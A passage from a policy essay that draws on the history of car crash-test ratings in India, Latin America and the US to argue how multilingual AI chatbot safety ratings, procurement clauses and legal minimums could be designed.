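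Hyundai then fitted rear seat belts that tighten at the start of a crash and give a little slack moments later. It also improved the structure of the car's side, and the 2025 Sonata got the top grade. Hyundai clearly designed these changes with the test in mind, but the belts should also protect passengers in similar crashes on the road.

Records of real crashes suggest that some earlier tuning for tests also made cars safer. IIHS (2025) reports that drivers of cars rated good in the driver-side small overlap test are 12% less likely to die in any frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, so even the makers that strengthened only the driver's side probably did some good.

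A chatbot developer could likewise train its model on several thousand Javanese crisis messages written with local counsellors, because it knows the rating covers such messages. The tester should welcome this if the chatbot also gives fewer unsafe answers to the hidden prompts, doesn't start refusing harmless questions, and doesn't get worse in other languages.

A test can stop being useful even when no one cheats. IIHS stopped rating child booster seats in 2024 because most of those on the market earned the highest grade, and it has replaced several crash tests with harder ones. An AI tester can drop prompts that nearly every chatbot now answers safely, but it should keep some of them in its monthly test because later fine-tuning can bring old failures back.

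## Using published ratings to change what companies sell

A rating makes people safer only if companies change their products or customers choose different ones. Global NCAP could not require either when it published its first Indian results in January 2014. Many cars sold in India now protect people far better, but the best-known account of how that happened comes from Global NCAP itself, and independent sales figures don't always support it.

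### From zero stars to five

The first five cars were the Maruti Suzuki Alto 800, Tata Nano, Ford Figo, Hyundai i10 and Volkswagen Polo. Together they made up about 20% of new cars sold in India in 2013, according to *Global NCAP's safer cars for India mission so far* (Wadhwa, 2019). All five got zero stars, and Volkswagen then stopped selling the Polo without airbags. Global NCAP gave the version with two airbags four stars.

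Other companies attacked the tests. Global NCAP's *SaferCarsForIndia Timeline* records that Andy Palmer, a Nissan vice-president, called them "absurd" in March 2014, although none of the five cars tested was a Nissan. That November, Global NCAP gave zero stars to the Maruti Suzuki Swift and the Datsun Go, and India's car industry association accused it of "scaremongering".

The Go's result was more embarrassing because Nissan had only just launched the car, under its budget brand Datsun, and the body was so weak that Global NCAP saw no point in fitting airbags. Max Mosley, then Global NCAP's chairman, wrote to Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, and Global NCAP published his demand that Nissan withdraw the car until it had redesigned the body.

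Nissan first told its dealers to point out safety features such as the collapsible steering column, according to Autocar Professional's *Nissan highlights Datsun Go's collapsible steering column to counter safety concerns*. The Guardian's *Nissan backs down over car safety controversy in India* (2015) reports that in March 2015 the company agreed to strengthen the Datsun Go's body and fit airbags. But Nissan's own statement in the same article offered only a driver's airbag "as an option" and unspecified changes to the base car, so someone who bought the cheapest Go might still get no airbag.

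The pressure didn't transform Datsun either. Wadhwa and Barooah (2019) reported in *Latest Global NCAP tests reveal made-in-India cars can be made safer* that the Datsun Redigo got one star that year, with a single airbag and an unstable structure.

In December 2018, Tata's Nexon became the first car in the campaign to earn five stars. By October 2019, Global NCAP had tested 31 models; the Nexon was still the only one with five stars, and five others had four. Half of the first 18 models tested under the tougher rules of July 2022 earned five stars, according to Autocar India's *Every Indian car, SUV tested by Global NCAP under new protocols* (2024).

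A higher share of top ratings in a harder test is good evidence that the best cars had improved. It is weaker evidence about the whole market, because some makers now submit cars they expect to do well. RS reports that Nissan submitted its Magnite, got four stars, improved the car, then resubmitted it and got five. The Citroën ë-C3 and the first version of the Kia Carens tested under the new rules still got zero stars in results published in 2024, ten years after the campaign began. Legal crash standards also took effect during the campaign, so ratings can't account for all of the improvement.

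### Toyota's 19%

The best-known figure on Indian buyers comes from Toyota, which made airbags standard on all its models there in late 2014. The Japan Times (2015) reported that Toyota's sales rose 19% over the next eight months, while the industry's rose 5%. Global NCAP's timeline includes the 19% but not the industry figure.

Nobody knows how many cars Toyota would have sold without the airbags. The 19% probably compares sales with the same months a year earlier. If so, it makes Toyota's result look better than it was, because labour unrest had reduced the earlier sales. *Labour unrest hits Toyota sales in March* (Kulkarni, 2014) reports that the unrest cut domestic sales in March 2014 to 8,206 cars, 57.8% fewer than in March 2013. Normal production resumed only on 22 April, according to Business Standard's *Toyota Kirloskar sales decline 20% in April* (2014).

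| Month | Toyota's domestic sales, 2014 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 8,206 | 13,333 | +62% |
| April | 7,562 | 12,325 | +63% |
| May | 11,831 | 11,511 | −3% |

The 2015 figures come from Autocar Professional's *Toyota Kirloskar Motor sells 13,333 cars in March, up 62% YoY* (2015) and *Toyota Kirloskar Motor sales up 63% in April 2015* (2015), and, for May, from Toyota Kirloskar Motor's *Newly launched Camry registers 51% growth* (2015). Toyota closed its plant for two days that May.

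By a rough calculation, growth falls from 19% to about 9% without the weak spring months of March and April. Toyota sold 128,811 cars in India in the financial year that ended in March 2014, or about 86,000 per eight months. Growth of 19% on that base is about 16,300 cars, and March and April account for 9,890 of them.

Toyota launched a revised version of its Etios cars in October 2014 and made airbags standard at the same time. Sales of the Etios range rose 12% from October to May, according to Business Standard's *Safety pays off for Toyota*, but the new styling may explain part of the increase. *Non-Price Determinants of Automotive Demand*, a study of market shares in the United States, found that restyling had by far the most consistent effect on demand, while adding safety equipment had very little effect.

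Maruti Suzuki also sold well that spring, although airbags were not standard on its cheapest cars. Its Alto and Wagon R together sold 36% more in April 2015 than a year earlier, according to Autocar Professional's *Maruti, Hyundai, Honda, Toyota clock high growth in April sales* (2015). However, April 2014 had been a poor month for the whole industry.

Toyota's figures at least show that its sales grew even though the airbags made its cars more expensive. A company that says safety equipment will drive its customers away should have to explain why that didn't happen to Toyota.

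### Low ratings and popular cars

Modi's *Car sales growth drives over failure in crash test* examines whether bad ratings reduced sales of the five cars that got zero stars in 2014. Two years later, sales of the Alto were flat, and those of the Figo and the Nano had grown. Sales of the i10 and the Polo had fallen, but Modi attributes this to a newer Hyundai model and to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. An analyst at the research firm JATO Dynamics told Modi that ratings had "no impact in the mass market".

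These figures have no control group either. Ford launched a new Figo in 2015, which could have hidden a drop in sales caused by the rating. The Guardian quotes David Ward, who ran Global NCAP, as saying that the publicity did hurt sales of the Datsun Go, but it gives no numbers.

When buyers had to pay extra for safety, few did. In 2016 Business Standard reported that less than 2% of Alto and Wagon R buyers had chosen the optional airbag. For the more expensive Swift and Dzire, the share was 10% to 15%.

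Maruti Suzuki is still India's largest carmaker, although several of its cars got one star under the 2022 rules. Its market share fell to 39.26% in the year to March 2026, the lowest in 13 years, according to Outlook Business' *Maruti Suzuki Loses Market Grip Amid SUV Shift*. Mahindra and Tata, which both sell five-star cars, gained share, but they are also strong in SUVs and similar vehicles, which now make up about 67% of the market. Maruti still has around 67% of sales in the segment that includes the Wagon R, which got one star in 2023. Demand for SUVs explains these figures at least as well as demand for higher safety ratings.

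### Better evidence from the United States

In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) separated the effect of a safety award on car sales from the effect of the crash-test results behind it. IIHS gives its Top Safety Pick award to cars that meet a list of conditions, which change most years, so two cars with the same crash results can differ in whether they get the award. Duong and Scott compared sales in Texas from 2014 to 2019 while holding the individual test results constant.

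The award raised a model's sales by about 11%, which would take a typical model from 0.6% of the market to about 0.66%. Part of this increase probably comes from makers and dealers advertising the award, so the estimate measures the award's overall effect, not just the response of buyers who look up ratings.

Poor ratings seem to affect sales less than good ones do. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) describes dealer surveys conducted after a new crash test. Volvo dealers said sales of the well-rated S60 rose 41% in a week, and Subaru dealers reported a 14% rise for the Forester. Sales of the poorly rated Jeep Patriot fell just 2%. One week's sales are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the Indian figures. The Rover 100's quick exit from British showrooms after its one-star rating may have been unusual.

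Liu, Ranjan and Shiller found in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (2020) that American buyers also pay more attention to a simple badge than to the scores behind it. An AI tester that hopes to influence customers should therefore make its overall grade easy to find and understand.

### Customers, rivals, head offices and large buyers

For AI in a smaller market, pressure from individual customers is likely to be weaker still. Many people pay nothing for a chatbot, so they can't put pressure on a company by taking their money elsewhere. Someone who uses a bank's app doesn't choose the model inside it. Safety is also harder to inspect, since a driver can at least check how many airbags a car has, but someone who asks a chatbot in Javanese about a loan can't see how it would answer a person in crisis.

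A prominent label might help a little. Global NCAP's *Building A Market For Safer Vehicles In India* says that new cars in the United States have carried crash ratings on their window label since 2012, and argues for a similar label in India. A telecoms company could show customers a chatbot's rating when they first open it. But labels have limits, since 59% of Americans surveyed in YouGov's *Are you able to name what's factored in a car's safety rating?* didn't know their own car's official rating.

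Competition can make a rating matter even if few customers look for it. Nissan presumably wouldn't have improved and resubmitted the Magnite if five stars didn't help sell cars. Maruti now promotes the five stars of its Victoris SUV too, and Outlook Business' *Can Maruti Shake Off its Small-Car Image to Win Back Market Share* presents the car as a sign that the company is ready to compete on safety. An Indonesian telecoms operator whose chatbot does well in Javanese could also advertise its grade, and a competitor would have to respond. This works only if at least two companies want the same customers. In Burmese or Khmer there may be just one serious product, or several whose makers treat the language as an afterthought.

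A bad result can also embarrass a company's head office. Mosley had sent Nissan's chief executive two private letters about cars in Latin America and, according to The Guardian, never received a reply. His public letter about the Go was followed by meetings and changes to the car. This is only one company, but it suggests a tester should tell a developer about a result in private and set a date for publishing it.

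Companies may fix the problem only where people complain. Autocar Professional's *Global NCAP calls out global safety disparity, urges minimum standards* (2021) reports that Renault considerably strengthened its Kwid for Brazil after a public outcry there. Global NCAP's technical director said the Indian version had far fewer reinforcements in its front pillars. AI companies could do the same by improving their models in Indonesian but not in Burmese. They have less reason to than carmakers, because copying a better model costs almost nothing, whereas every reinforced car needs more steel.

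When a model comes from a global developer, the tester should offer the story to newspapers in the developer's home country as well as to local ones. The company may earn too little in Myanmar to care about losing customers there, but it has investors, staff and regulators at home. Press coverage is less likely to change open-weight models, because the original developer can say that someone else adapted the model, and the adapter may be a small group that few people have heard of.

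The fourth source of pressure is organisations that buy in bulk. Global NCAP's *Democratising vehicle safety in Africa* (2026) describes how its ratings complement a road-safety index from the FIA, the international motoring federation, that helps organisations choose safer vehicles. It gives no figures on whether this has changed what makers sell, so the record of cars offers little proof that fleet buyers influence manufacturers. The case for large buyers is stronger in AI because governments, banks, telecoms companies and schools choose models on behalf of thousands or millions of people, can demand information that no individual customer could get, and have contracts that suppliers want to keep.

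### A minimum rating in a tender

Suppose a provincial health office in Indonesia wants a chatbot to answer questions about clinics and benefits in Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. It could put these conditions in its tender:

- The chatbot must have at least three stars in every language in which the office will offer it, based on hidden prompts.
- The tester must have examined the complete product within the past six months, including the supplier's filters and system prompt.
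- The chatbot may refuse no more than 10% of harmless requests in any of the languages.
- The supplier must announce changes to the model, filters or system prompt four weeks ahead and allow a new test.
- If a rating falls below three stars, the supplier has 30 days to restore it. After that the office can withhold payment, and after 90 days it can end the contract.

The separate limit on refusals is necessary because a chatbot that refuses a quarter of harmless requests could still get three stars under the caps suggested earlier.

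Three suppliers bid. The tester has sent each product 500 prompts in each language and uses the same star limits as in the earlier five-language example, where three stars means fewer than 20% unsafe answers:

| Bid | Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a global model | 3% (5 stars) | 8% (4 stars) | 24% (2 stars) | 11.7% |
| B, a localised model | 7% (4 stars) | 13% (3 stars) | 16% (3 stars) | 12% |
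| C, the cheapest | 12% (3 stars) | 22% (2 stars) | 31% (1 star) | 21.7% |

A would come out slightly ahead in a tender that used the average, but only B qualifies under the clause. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margins of error for the Sundanese results are about 3.7 points for A and 3.2 for B, and neither range includes the 20% limit.

The office shouldn't reject A immediately. It could give all bidders six weeks to improve and then have the tester retest them with new prompts. If the supplier fixes A's Sundanese, the office gets two qualified bids and can negotiate on price. Other Sundanese speakers may benefit too if the supplier puts the fix into its main product, not just the office's version, and the office can ask for that in the contract.

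A pass mark encourages companies just below it to improve, but companies above it gain nothing by doing more. Liu and colleagues describe this weakness in crash ratings. To reward further improvement, the office could compare bids as if each additional star in a product's weakest language made the bid 3% cheaper. The percentage is a matter of judgement, but the office must publish it before the bids arrive.

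One provincial contract may be too small to interest a global developer. But if ten banks and five ministries use the same clause, a supplier that improves its product once can bid for all of them, and the buyers can rely on the same published rating. When no product qualifies in one language, such as Sundanese, the office could launch the chatbot in the others and have staff answer Sundanese questions by phone, instead of quietly lowering the minimum.

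The clause does not affect the free chatbots that people in the province already have on their phones. A tester who wants to improve those still depends on rivals, newspapers and the companies' concern for their reputation.

### When someone else gets hurt

Car buyers have a selfish reason to care about star ratings, because the ratings mostly describe how well a car protects the people inside it. But many AI harms fall on people other than the user. If a chatbot writes a convincing message from a fake bank, the recipient loses money to the person who asked for it.

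Unlike a poor crash rating, a low rating for an AI model could attract some customers, because a fraudster may look for the chatbot with the worst score on fraud. The tester should still publish the grade, since honest customers and large buyers need it, but withhold the prompts and tricks that worked until the company has had time to fix the weaknesses they exposed.

The nearest case in car testing is pedestrian protection. A driver gains little from a front end that injures pedestrians less. Liu and colleagues explain that carmakers may then do too little because a company improves a car when that wins over buyers undecided between it and a rival, and pedestrians aren't among those buyers.

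Crash testers combine protection for people inside and outside the car in one grade. Global NCAP requires pedestrian protection for its higher ratings, so a carmaker that wants five stars to impress drivers must also protect pedestrians. An AI tester could similarly require a chatbot to earn a minimum score for preventing fraud, harassment and other harms to people who don't use it before giving it more than two stars. Customers who just want a good chatbot would then also reward companies for protecting other people. But the rating would give a company satisfied with two stars no reason to add that protection.

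Vehicle weight illustrates how a rating could do harm by rewarding the wrong thing. In two-car crashes in Texas, Duong and Scott estimate that every extra 1,000 pounds (454 kg) in the other car raised the risk of a death in one's own by about 31% of the average risk. Heavier cars protect their own occupants but endanger people in other cars, and American frontal ratings give no credit for that protection. If they did, Duong and Scott calculate, buyers would choose heavier cars, with an immediate cost to others of up to $215 million from additional deaths.

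AI testers face a similar problem when they rate helpfulness. Many customers like a chatbot that never refuses, some because it will help them harm others. Testers should therefore give credit only for answering harmless requests.

Such ratings can influence companies through reputation and procurement even if selfish customers don't support them. A newspaper can report that a chatbot writes scam messages in Javanese, and the company may act even if its paying customers don't mind. A ministry answers to the victims of fraud as well as to the people who use its services, so it has a reason to buy from suppliers that protect both. This argument is convincing for companies with a brand or a public contract to lose, but a rating won't stop someone who downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it in private.

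### Motorcycles and local builders

In 2014, R.C. Bhargava, the chairman of Maruti Suzuki, argued against Global NCAP's recommendations. According to *Small car makers must ensure safety* (2014), a critical column in The Hans India, he said that a basic Maruti is safer than a motorcycle or scooter, and that adding even 20,000 rupees to the price would leave some families on two-wheelers. Firstpost's *Maruti Suzuki may quit the small car market if costs turn unviable* reports that he made the same point eight years later about a proposal for more airbags, and noted that people on two-wheelers accounted for 43% of India's road deaths.

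The logic is sound, and a short calculation shows how strong it could be. Suppose better protection cuts the risk of death in a small car by a share r, a two-wheeler is k times as dangerous as the old car, and the higher price pushes a share f of buyers back to two wheels. The deaths avoided and the deaths added cancel out when

f = r / (k − 1 + r)

According to the World Bank, two-wheelers are 30 times more prone to accidents than cars. If the risk of death differed by as much, and a safer car cut its occupants' risk by 30%, the benefit would be cancelled if 1% of buyers (0.3 / 29.3) rode two-wheelers instead. If two-wheelers were only five times as dangerous, the break-even point would be 7%. The World Bank's figure counts accidents, not deaths, so the break-even point is uncertain, but it may well be low.

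The decisive fact is how many families go back to two-wheelers. Ward estimated that two airbags and a stronger body for the Datsun Go would cost about $200. This is probably a low estimate, because Ward was campaigning for the change. Toyota's sales grew despite the added cost, but its customers may have had more money than people choosing between an Alto and a scooter. To estimate how many families switch back, researchers could interview people who left a showroom without buying a car, and compare towns where the price of the cheapest models rose by different amounts.

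The objection is also stronger against a legal requirement than against a rating. A family can still buy a car with zero stars, unless the rating persuades the maker to withdraw the cheapest version, as Volkswagen did with the Polo. Maruti itself later planned to fit six airbags in every car during 2025, according to Autocar Professional's *Maruti Suzuki to Equip All Cars with Six Airbags This Year*, even though its small-car sales had just fallen 9%. Bhargava still says the cost of regulation makes small cars unaffordable, while others point to taxes, fuel prices, stagnant incomes and a shift to larger cars.

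A local AI builder could make a similar complaint. Google or OpenAI can assign a team to a new test, while a company with 20 employees may have nobody to spare. If strict ratings shut the smaller company out of tenders, the province may end up with a foreign model that understands Sundanese less well, or no model at all. The country could also lose engineers who know how to build and repair such models.

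Local products can compete, as the regional model SeaLLMs did in the Indonesian test. But a test translated entirely from English would favour companies that have spent years preparing for English tests, while prompts from local experts would reward local knowledge.

Safety training can also be cheap. Sailor2 was repaired with about 2,000 safe answers. If a native speaker spent 15 minutes writing and checking each one, the work would take 500 hours, or about three months full-time. A small company can probably afford this once. Repeating it in six languages and after every change of base model would be harder, so a tester could help by releasing its retired prompts with examples of good answers.

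Buyers can collect the evidence to settle the question. For two years after introducing a minimum rating, the health office and similar buyers could record how many local companies bid, what they charged, how much each spent to reach three stars, and why any dropped out. They should compare these results with similar tenders that had no minimum. They also need to know what people used instead when a local product disappeared. If most local builders reach the minimum within a few months, the objection is weak. If they leave and their users switch to chatbots that are less safe in Sundanese, the minimum has done harm, and the buyers should phase it in more slowly or pay for the repairs.

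## Turning a rating into a legal minimum

A minimum rating in a tender protects only the people who use that buyer's chatbot, and a carmaker that doesn't mind a bad rating can keep selling the car. A legal minimum can solve both problems by covering every product on sale.

### Cars that ratings don't reach

*The potential for vehicle safety standards to prevent deaths and injuries* (Wallbank, Kent and colleagues, 2019), a report by the British research company TRL, looked at the stars Latin NCAP had awarded for adult protection since 2010. The spread of ratings in 2016–2018 was much like that in 2010–2012. Four and five stars were more common in 2013–2015, but carmakers sponsored 58% of the tests in those years, up from 42%, and they tend to submit their best cars. The most popular models had changed little.

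Latin NCAP had added a side crash test by then, which made the same star rating somewhat harder to earn, so the comparison may understate progress. Even so, the researchers estimated that cars in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico were about 15 years behind British cars in 2016.

A voluntary programme can miss bad cars altogether. According to the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' *Implementation of Bharat NCAP for Vehicle Safety* (2025), India's state-run programme had rated 14 models by March 2025, giving thirteen of them five stars and one four stars. Makers decide whether to take part, so these results provide little information about the cars they didn't submit.

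The law works differently. India's frontal crash standard, the Automotive Industry Standards Committee's *Requirements for the Protection of the Occupants* (2008), has a list of conditions that a car must meet in a single crash. For example:

- The dummy's ribs compress by no more than 50 mm.
- No door opens during the crash.
- Afterwards, at least one door in each row opens without tools.
- Any continuous fuel leak stays below about 30 grams a minute.

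A car that misses one condition fails, however well it does on the others. But the limits are loose. Global NCAP takes away all of a car's points if the dummy's ribs compress by more than 42 mm, and it tests at a higher speed. A car with a rib compression of 45 mm could therefore be legal in India and get zero stars.

### What India had already planned

The committee published this standard, based on UN Regulation 94, in August 2008, more than five years before Global NCAP's first Indian results. The committee expected crash rules to follow within a few years, but on 20 February 2014, three weeks after the results came out, a minister told parliament that India still had no mandatory full-vehicle crash rules. In the same answer, recorded in the Ministry of Heavy Industries and Public Enterprises' *Safety Standards for Small Cars* (2014), he explained that the government was still building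 the laboratories.

The government then moved faster. Global NCAP (2014) presented its results to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum in March, where India's representative said the country had already acted on its recommendations but needed time to develop testing capacity. Later that month the road transport ministry set up a committee. Motown India reports that the ministry did so because of Global NCAP's presentation in Delhi, and that the committee chose dates for the crash rules on 3 December 2014. The table shows when the main rules took effect, based on the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' *Safety Compliance of New Vehicles* (2021) and, for the driver's airbag, Global NCAP.

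| Requirement | New models | All new cars |
|---|---|---|
| Front and side crash tests | October 2017 | October 2019 |
| Pedestrian protection | October 2018 | October 2020 |
| Driver's airbag | – | July 2019 |
| Front passenger's airbag | April 2021 | December 2021 |

Global NCAP probably deserves some credit for the dates, because the earlier plan had slipped and an Indian official linked the new measures to Global NCAP's recommendations. It doesn't deserve credit for the text of the standard or the plan to build laboratories. How much it influenced the dates is uncertain, because another minister said in December 2014 that the tests would start once the laboratories were ready. India might therefore have introduced them at about the same time without the publicity.

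Even with that publicity, three years and eight months passed between the first results and the first crash rule for new models, and older designs had another two years to comply. An AI regulator that took as long could be writing rules for products that nobody uses any more.

### The court order in Assam

In 2015, three people from Guwahati, the largest city in Assam, tried a quicker route by asking the Gauhati High Court to stop sales of unsafe small cars. The court issued an interim order stopping sales of cars of up to 1,500 kg that had not undergone crash and emission tests. The order covered Assam, Nagaland, Mizoram and Arunachal Pradesh. *Gauhati High Court bans sale of small passenger vehicles* (Barooah, 2015) reports that the court cited the November 2014 crash tests but attributed them to Euro NCAP. Dealers stopped selling the cars after Assam's transport department passed on the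 order in early August.

India's car industry association replied that every car on sale met the existing standards. The petitioners had gone to court because they thought those standards were too weak. Autocar Professional's *Gauhati High Court reverses order, car sales resume in Assam* (2015) reports that on 26 August the court let sales resume for cars that the authorities had certified under those same standards. Sales of small cars had fallen by up to 60%.

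In *Union of India v. Rita Das Mozumdar* (2018), the Supreme Court of India closed the remaining cases without ruling on the merits and told the petitioners to send suggestions to the ministry. The crash results had given a court a reason to act but no legal limit to enforce. An AI tester whose findings reach a court could face the same problem, especially in a country with no safety standard for chatbots.

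### Six airbags, or a good result

In January 2022, India's road transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, approved a draft rule requiring six airbags. He later postponed it to October 2023 and then dropped it. The Wire's *No need for carmakers to make it mandatory to install six airbags* quotes him as saying that companies were already fitting and advertising the airbags, and that those that didn't would lose sales. Autocar Professional's *Government to refrain from making six airbags mandatory in cars* notes that his ministry had launched Bharat NCAP three weeks before he dropped the rule.

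A rating programme can therefore give a government a reason not to legislate. Gadkari's argument is reasonable for equipment beyond the minimum, since Maruti Suzuki later planned to fit six airbags in all its cars without a rule. It is much weaker for the minimum, because some buyers will always choose the cheapest car. Global NCAP's leaders had asked India for both ratings and regulation. In WardsAuto's *India to launch NCAP test following criticisms over vehicle safety*, Max Mosley welcomed a national rating programme but said that India also needed regulations based on the UN's crash tests.

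Requiring equipment also doesn't guarantee that it will protect people. An inspector can easily count a car's airbags, but an airbag can be too small, as the Indian Duster's was. The AI equivalent would be a law requiring every chatbot to have a safety filter. A company could comply in Myanmar by using OpenAI's moderation service, which caught none of the harmful Burmese requests in the South-East Asian filter test. A regulator should therefore test the chatbot's answers, as the crash standard measures the dummy's injuries.

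### Mexico's missed dates

When Global NCAP and its partners crashed the Nissan Tsuru in 2016, Mexico had already published a standard that would require front and side crash tests. In March 2019, Wallbank and colleagues reported that the standard's start dates were close but Mexico seemed unlikely to meet them, and that they could find no new dates. Argentina and Brazil had already introduced frontal crash rules, and Chile accepted the European rules for front and side crashes.

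Brazil's law had a different weakness, in that no one checked whether the cars leaving the factory matched the approved one. Under India's rules, official agencies test cars taken from the production line as well as the prototype, according to Motown India. Daihatsu's altered doors show why that matters. An AI law needs a similar check that the chatbot the public uses is the one that passed.

Delaying a rule does lasting damage in a country that replaces its cars slowly. In 2015, 3% of Mexico's registered cars were less than a year old, compared with 7% in Chile. At that pace, a rule for new cars would cover only about 30% of Mexican cars after ten years.

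### A text that small countries can borrow

A small country can base its crash standard on UN Regulation 94, which specifies the barrier, the dummies, the measurements and the limits. India's standard follows it closely. A country can also join the UN's 1958 Agreement, whose members use common technical rules and recognise each other's approvals. It can then rely on a certificate from another member instead of building its own crash laboratory.

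The Pan American Health Organization's *Safer vehicles* describes Colombia as the first country in Latin America and the Caribbean to adopt these rules. Colombia passed the law in 2023, and its Constitutional Court approved it in June 2024. Only seven countries in the Americas had laws on both front and side crashes. The UN rules date from the 1990s, so having a text available clearly isn't enough to get countries to adopt it.

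AI regulators have nothing as complete to borrow. They could start with the shared set of prompts and the method for checking translations from the joint exercise in ten languages. Mutual recognition would only partly work. Vietnam could accept Singapore's results for English requests about weapons, but it couldn't use a certificate for Malay to judge how a chatbot answers in Vietnamese.

### How many lives the technology could save

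Three studies have modelled what safer vehicles could achieve in these regions. In 2020, Kavi Bhalla and Kevin Gleason of the University of Chicago estimated how many deaths would be prevented if every vehicle in Latin America and the Caribbean had proven technologies such as airbags, anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control. They took the effect of each technology from studies of real crashes, mostly in richer countries, and applied it to the region's deaths. UChicago Medicine's *Study shows how low-cost auto safety features would reduce traffic deaths* calls this a counterfactual analysis. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Improving the Crash Safety Performance of Vehicles Saves Lives* (2020) reports an estimated reduction of about 28%, or 33,000 deaths a year.

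Wallbank and colleagues estimated that a full set of rules in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico could save more than 25,000 lives between 2020 and 2030, allowing for the time it takes to replace old cars. Crash rules that the four countries had already adopted or planned, including Mexico's delayed ones, would save about 11,000 of these lives. New rules on stability control, pedestrian-friendly car fronts and automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists would save the other 14,000.

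Their figure for stability control shows how such a model works. They assumed that it prevents 38% of deaths in crashes where a driver loses control, and that 34.9% of car occupants who die are in such crashes. The share of all occupant deaths it could prevent is then

0.38 × 0.349 ≈ 13.3%

The second number is an average of British and American data, because the four countries had no suitable records. If drivers in Brazil lose control more or less often than that average, the estimate changes in proportion. Bloomberg Philanthropies, a funder of Global NCAP, paid for the study, and Global NCAP checked the cost figures in it.

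*Estimated potential death and disability averted with vehicle safety interventions* (Antona-Makoshi, Muslim and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar calculation for ten South-East Asian countries. It estimates that road deaths would fall by 30.7% (range 21.9% to 37.6%) if all vehicles had the technologies. It also estimates that more than 42,000 lives could be saved each year, or 39% of the region's 108,639 deaths. This higher figure appears to include another 8% from wider helmet use.

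The study's estimate is that universal seat-belt use would prevent 11.3% of deaths across the region, but its results for the ten countries, weighted by their deaths, come to only about 4%. The overall figure of 30.7% fits the country results. However, two-thirds of the people who die are motorcyclists, and much of the benefit comes from anti-lock brakes on motorcycles, so a crash rule for cars would prevent far fewer deaths.

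All three studies estimate the effect of technologies, but none measures how many lives a rating programme has saved or how many makers would have fitted the same equipment without one. AI researchers can't yet estimate even how much harm a given safeguard prevents.

### What AI laws require now

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to run the evaluations.

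Those powers may not reach people who adapt a model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. AI Singapore trained its smaller SEA-LION v4.8 model on another 150 billion tokens. If the original had been trained on ten trillion, the extra training would have taken about 1.5% as much computing power, far below the threshold. Yet Hawkins and colleagues quadrupled one model's compliance with harmful Portuguese requests using 1,000 harmless examples. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to whether an adapter has weakened the safeguards. Other parts of the Act cover some finished products, depending on their use.

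The United States relies on promises from AI companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment follows a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September and does not cover the companies that adapt models for Indonesia or Kenya.

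Two Asian laws are closer to what a smaller market could copy. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, asks companies that offer "high-impact" AI to try to get it verified or certified beforehand. Public bodies should consider certified products first, so the law uses the state's buying power to encourage certification without banning uncertified products. Vietnam's AI law, in effect since March 2026, requires high-risk systems to be assessed before use. A recognised outside body must assess those on an official list, while providers may assess the rest themselves, so whoever writes the list decides which systems need an outside assessment.

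### Which parts of a rating belong in law

Because a failed legal test can take a product off the market, the test has to give the same result when someone repeats it, cost little enough to cover every product, and leave little room for dispute. Some parts of an AI rating meet these conditions better than others:

| Part of the rating | Suitable for law? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the version, languages and results | Yes | Anyone can see if they are missing |
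| Checking that the public product is the tested one | Yes | The regulator can compare records and repeat the prompts |
| Clear requests for help with fraud, and clear messages from people in crisis | Yes, with a generous limit | Experts can agree on unacceptable answers beforehand |
| Small differences between grades | No | Chance can decide them |
| Attacks that experts invent as they go | No | Another team may not find the same weakness |
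| Local taboos and political opinions | No | People in the same country disagree about them |

The law should require these tests in every language a company offers its product in, and again after any change to the model or its filters. It should make the company that sells the finished product responsible for the result, though that company can pass the duty on to its supplier by contract.

A regulator could instead require an adapted model to be no less safe than its original. This would avoid deciding how much harm is acceptable, but unlike a fixed limit, which would apply to all models equally, it could ban one model while allowing a less safe one. In the Indonesian results, Sahabat-AI gave 19.3% unsafe answers and would fail because its original, Gemma 2, gave only 5.2%. Llama 3.1 gave 24.4% but could stay on sale because it is not an adapted model.

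Suppose the limit is 10% unsafe answers and the regulator sends each chatbot 500 prompts in a language. A chatbot whose true rate is exactly 10% would give 50 unsafe answers on average, with a typical random variation of

√(500 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 6.7

If the regulator fails only products with 66 or more, that chatbot has about a 1% chance of failing through bad luck. A chatbot with a true rate of 15% would fail about 88% of the time, but one with a rate of 12% would usually pass. The regulator could require a second failure on new prompts before it acts. That would cut the first chatbot's risk of failing through bad luck to about one in 10,000, but the chatbot with the 15% rate would then avoid action almost a quarter of the time.

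The law would thus ban clearly unsafe products but miss many that are slightly over the limit. Customers can still learn about those from a published rating. Native speakers should read every answer that counts towards a failure, because a company could easily challenge a ban based on an AI model's grading of answers in Telugu.

### When a weak test becomes law

Carmakers will try to influence a test that can keep their products off the market. Outlook's *We The Crash Test Dummies* reported that an early plan for India's rating programme had a slower frontal crash test and fewer checks than international programmes. Its industry sources blamed pressure from carmakers, who argued that tougher tests would make cars too expensive. Maruti Suzuki's chairman said standards should suit Indian traffic and not be "blindly copied from Europe".

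Autocar Professional's *Government working to bring crash testing to India* reported that the government originally planned to start voluntary ratings in October 2016. They started seven years later, with a frontal crash at 64 km/h. The legal crash test still runs at 56 km/h. The Ministry of Road Transport and Highways is already revising the ratings, and its *Draft AIS-197(Rev-1)* (2025) has separate sections on avoiding accidents and protecting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

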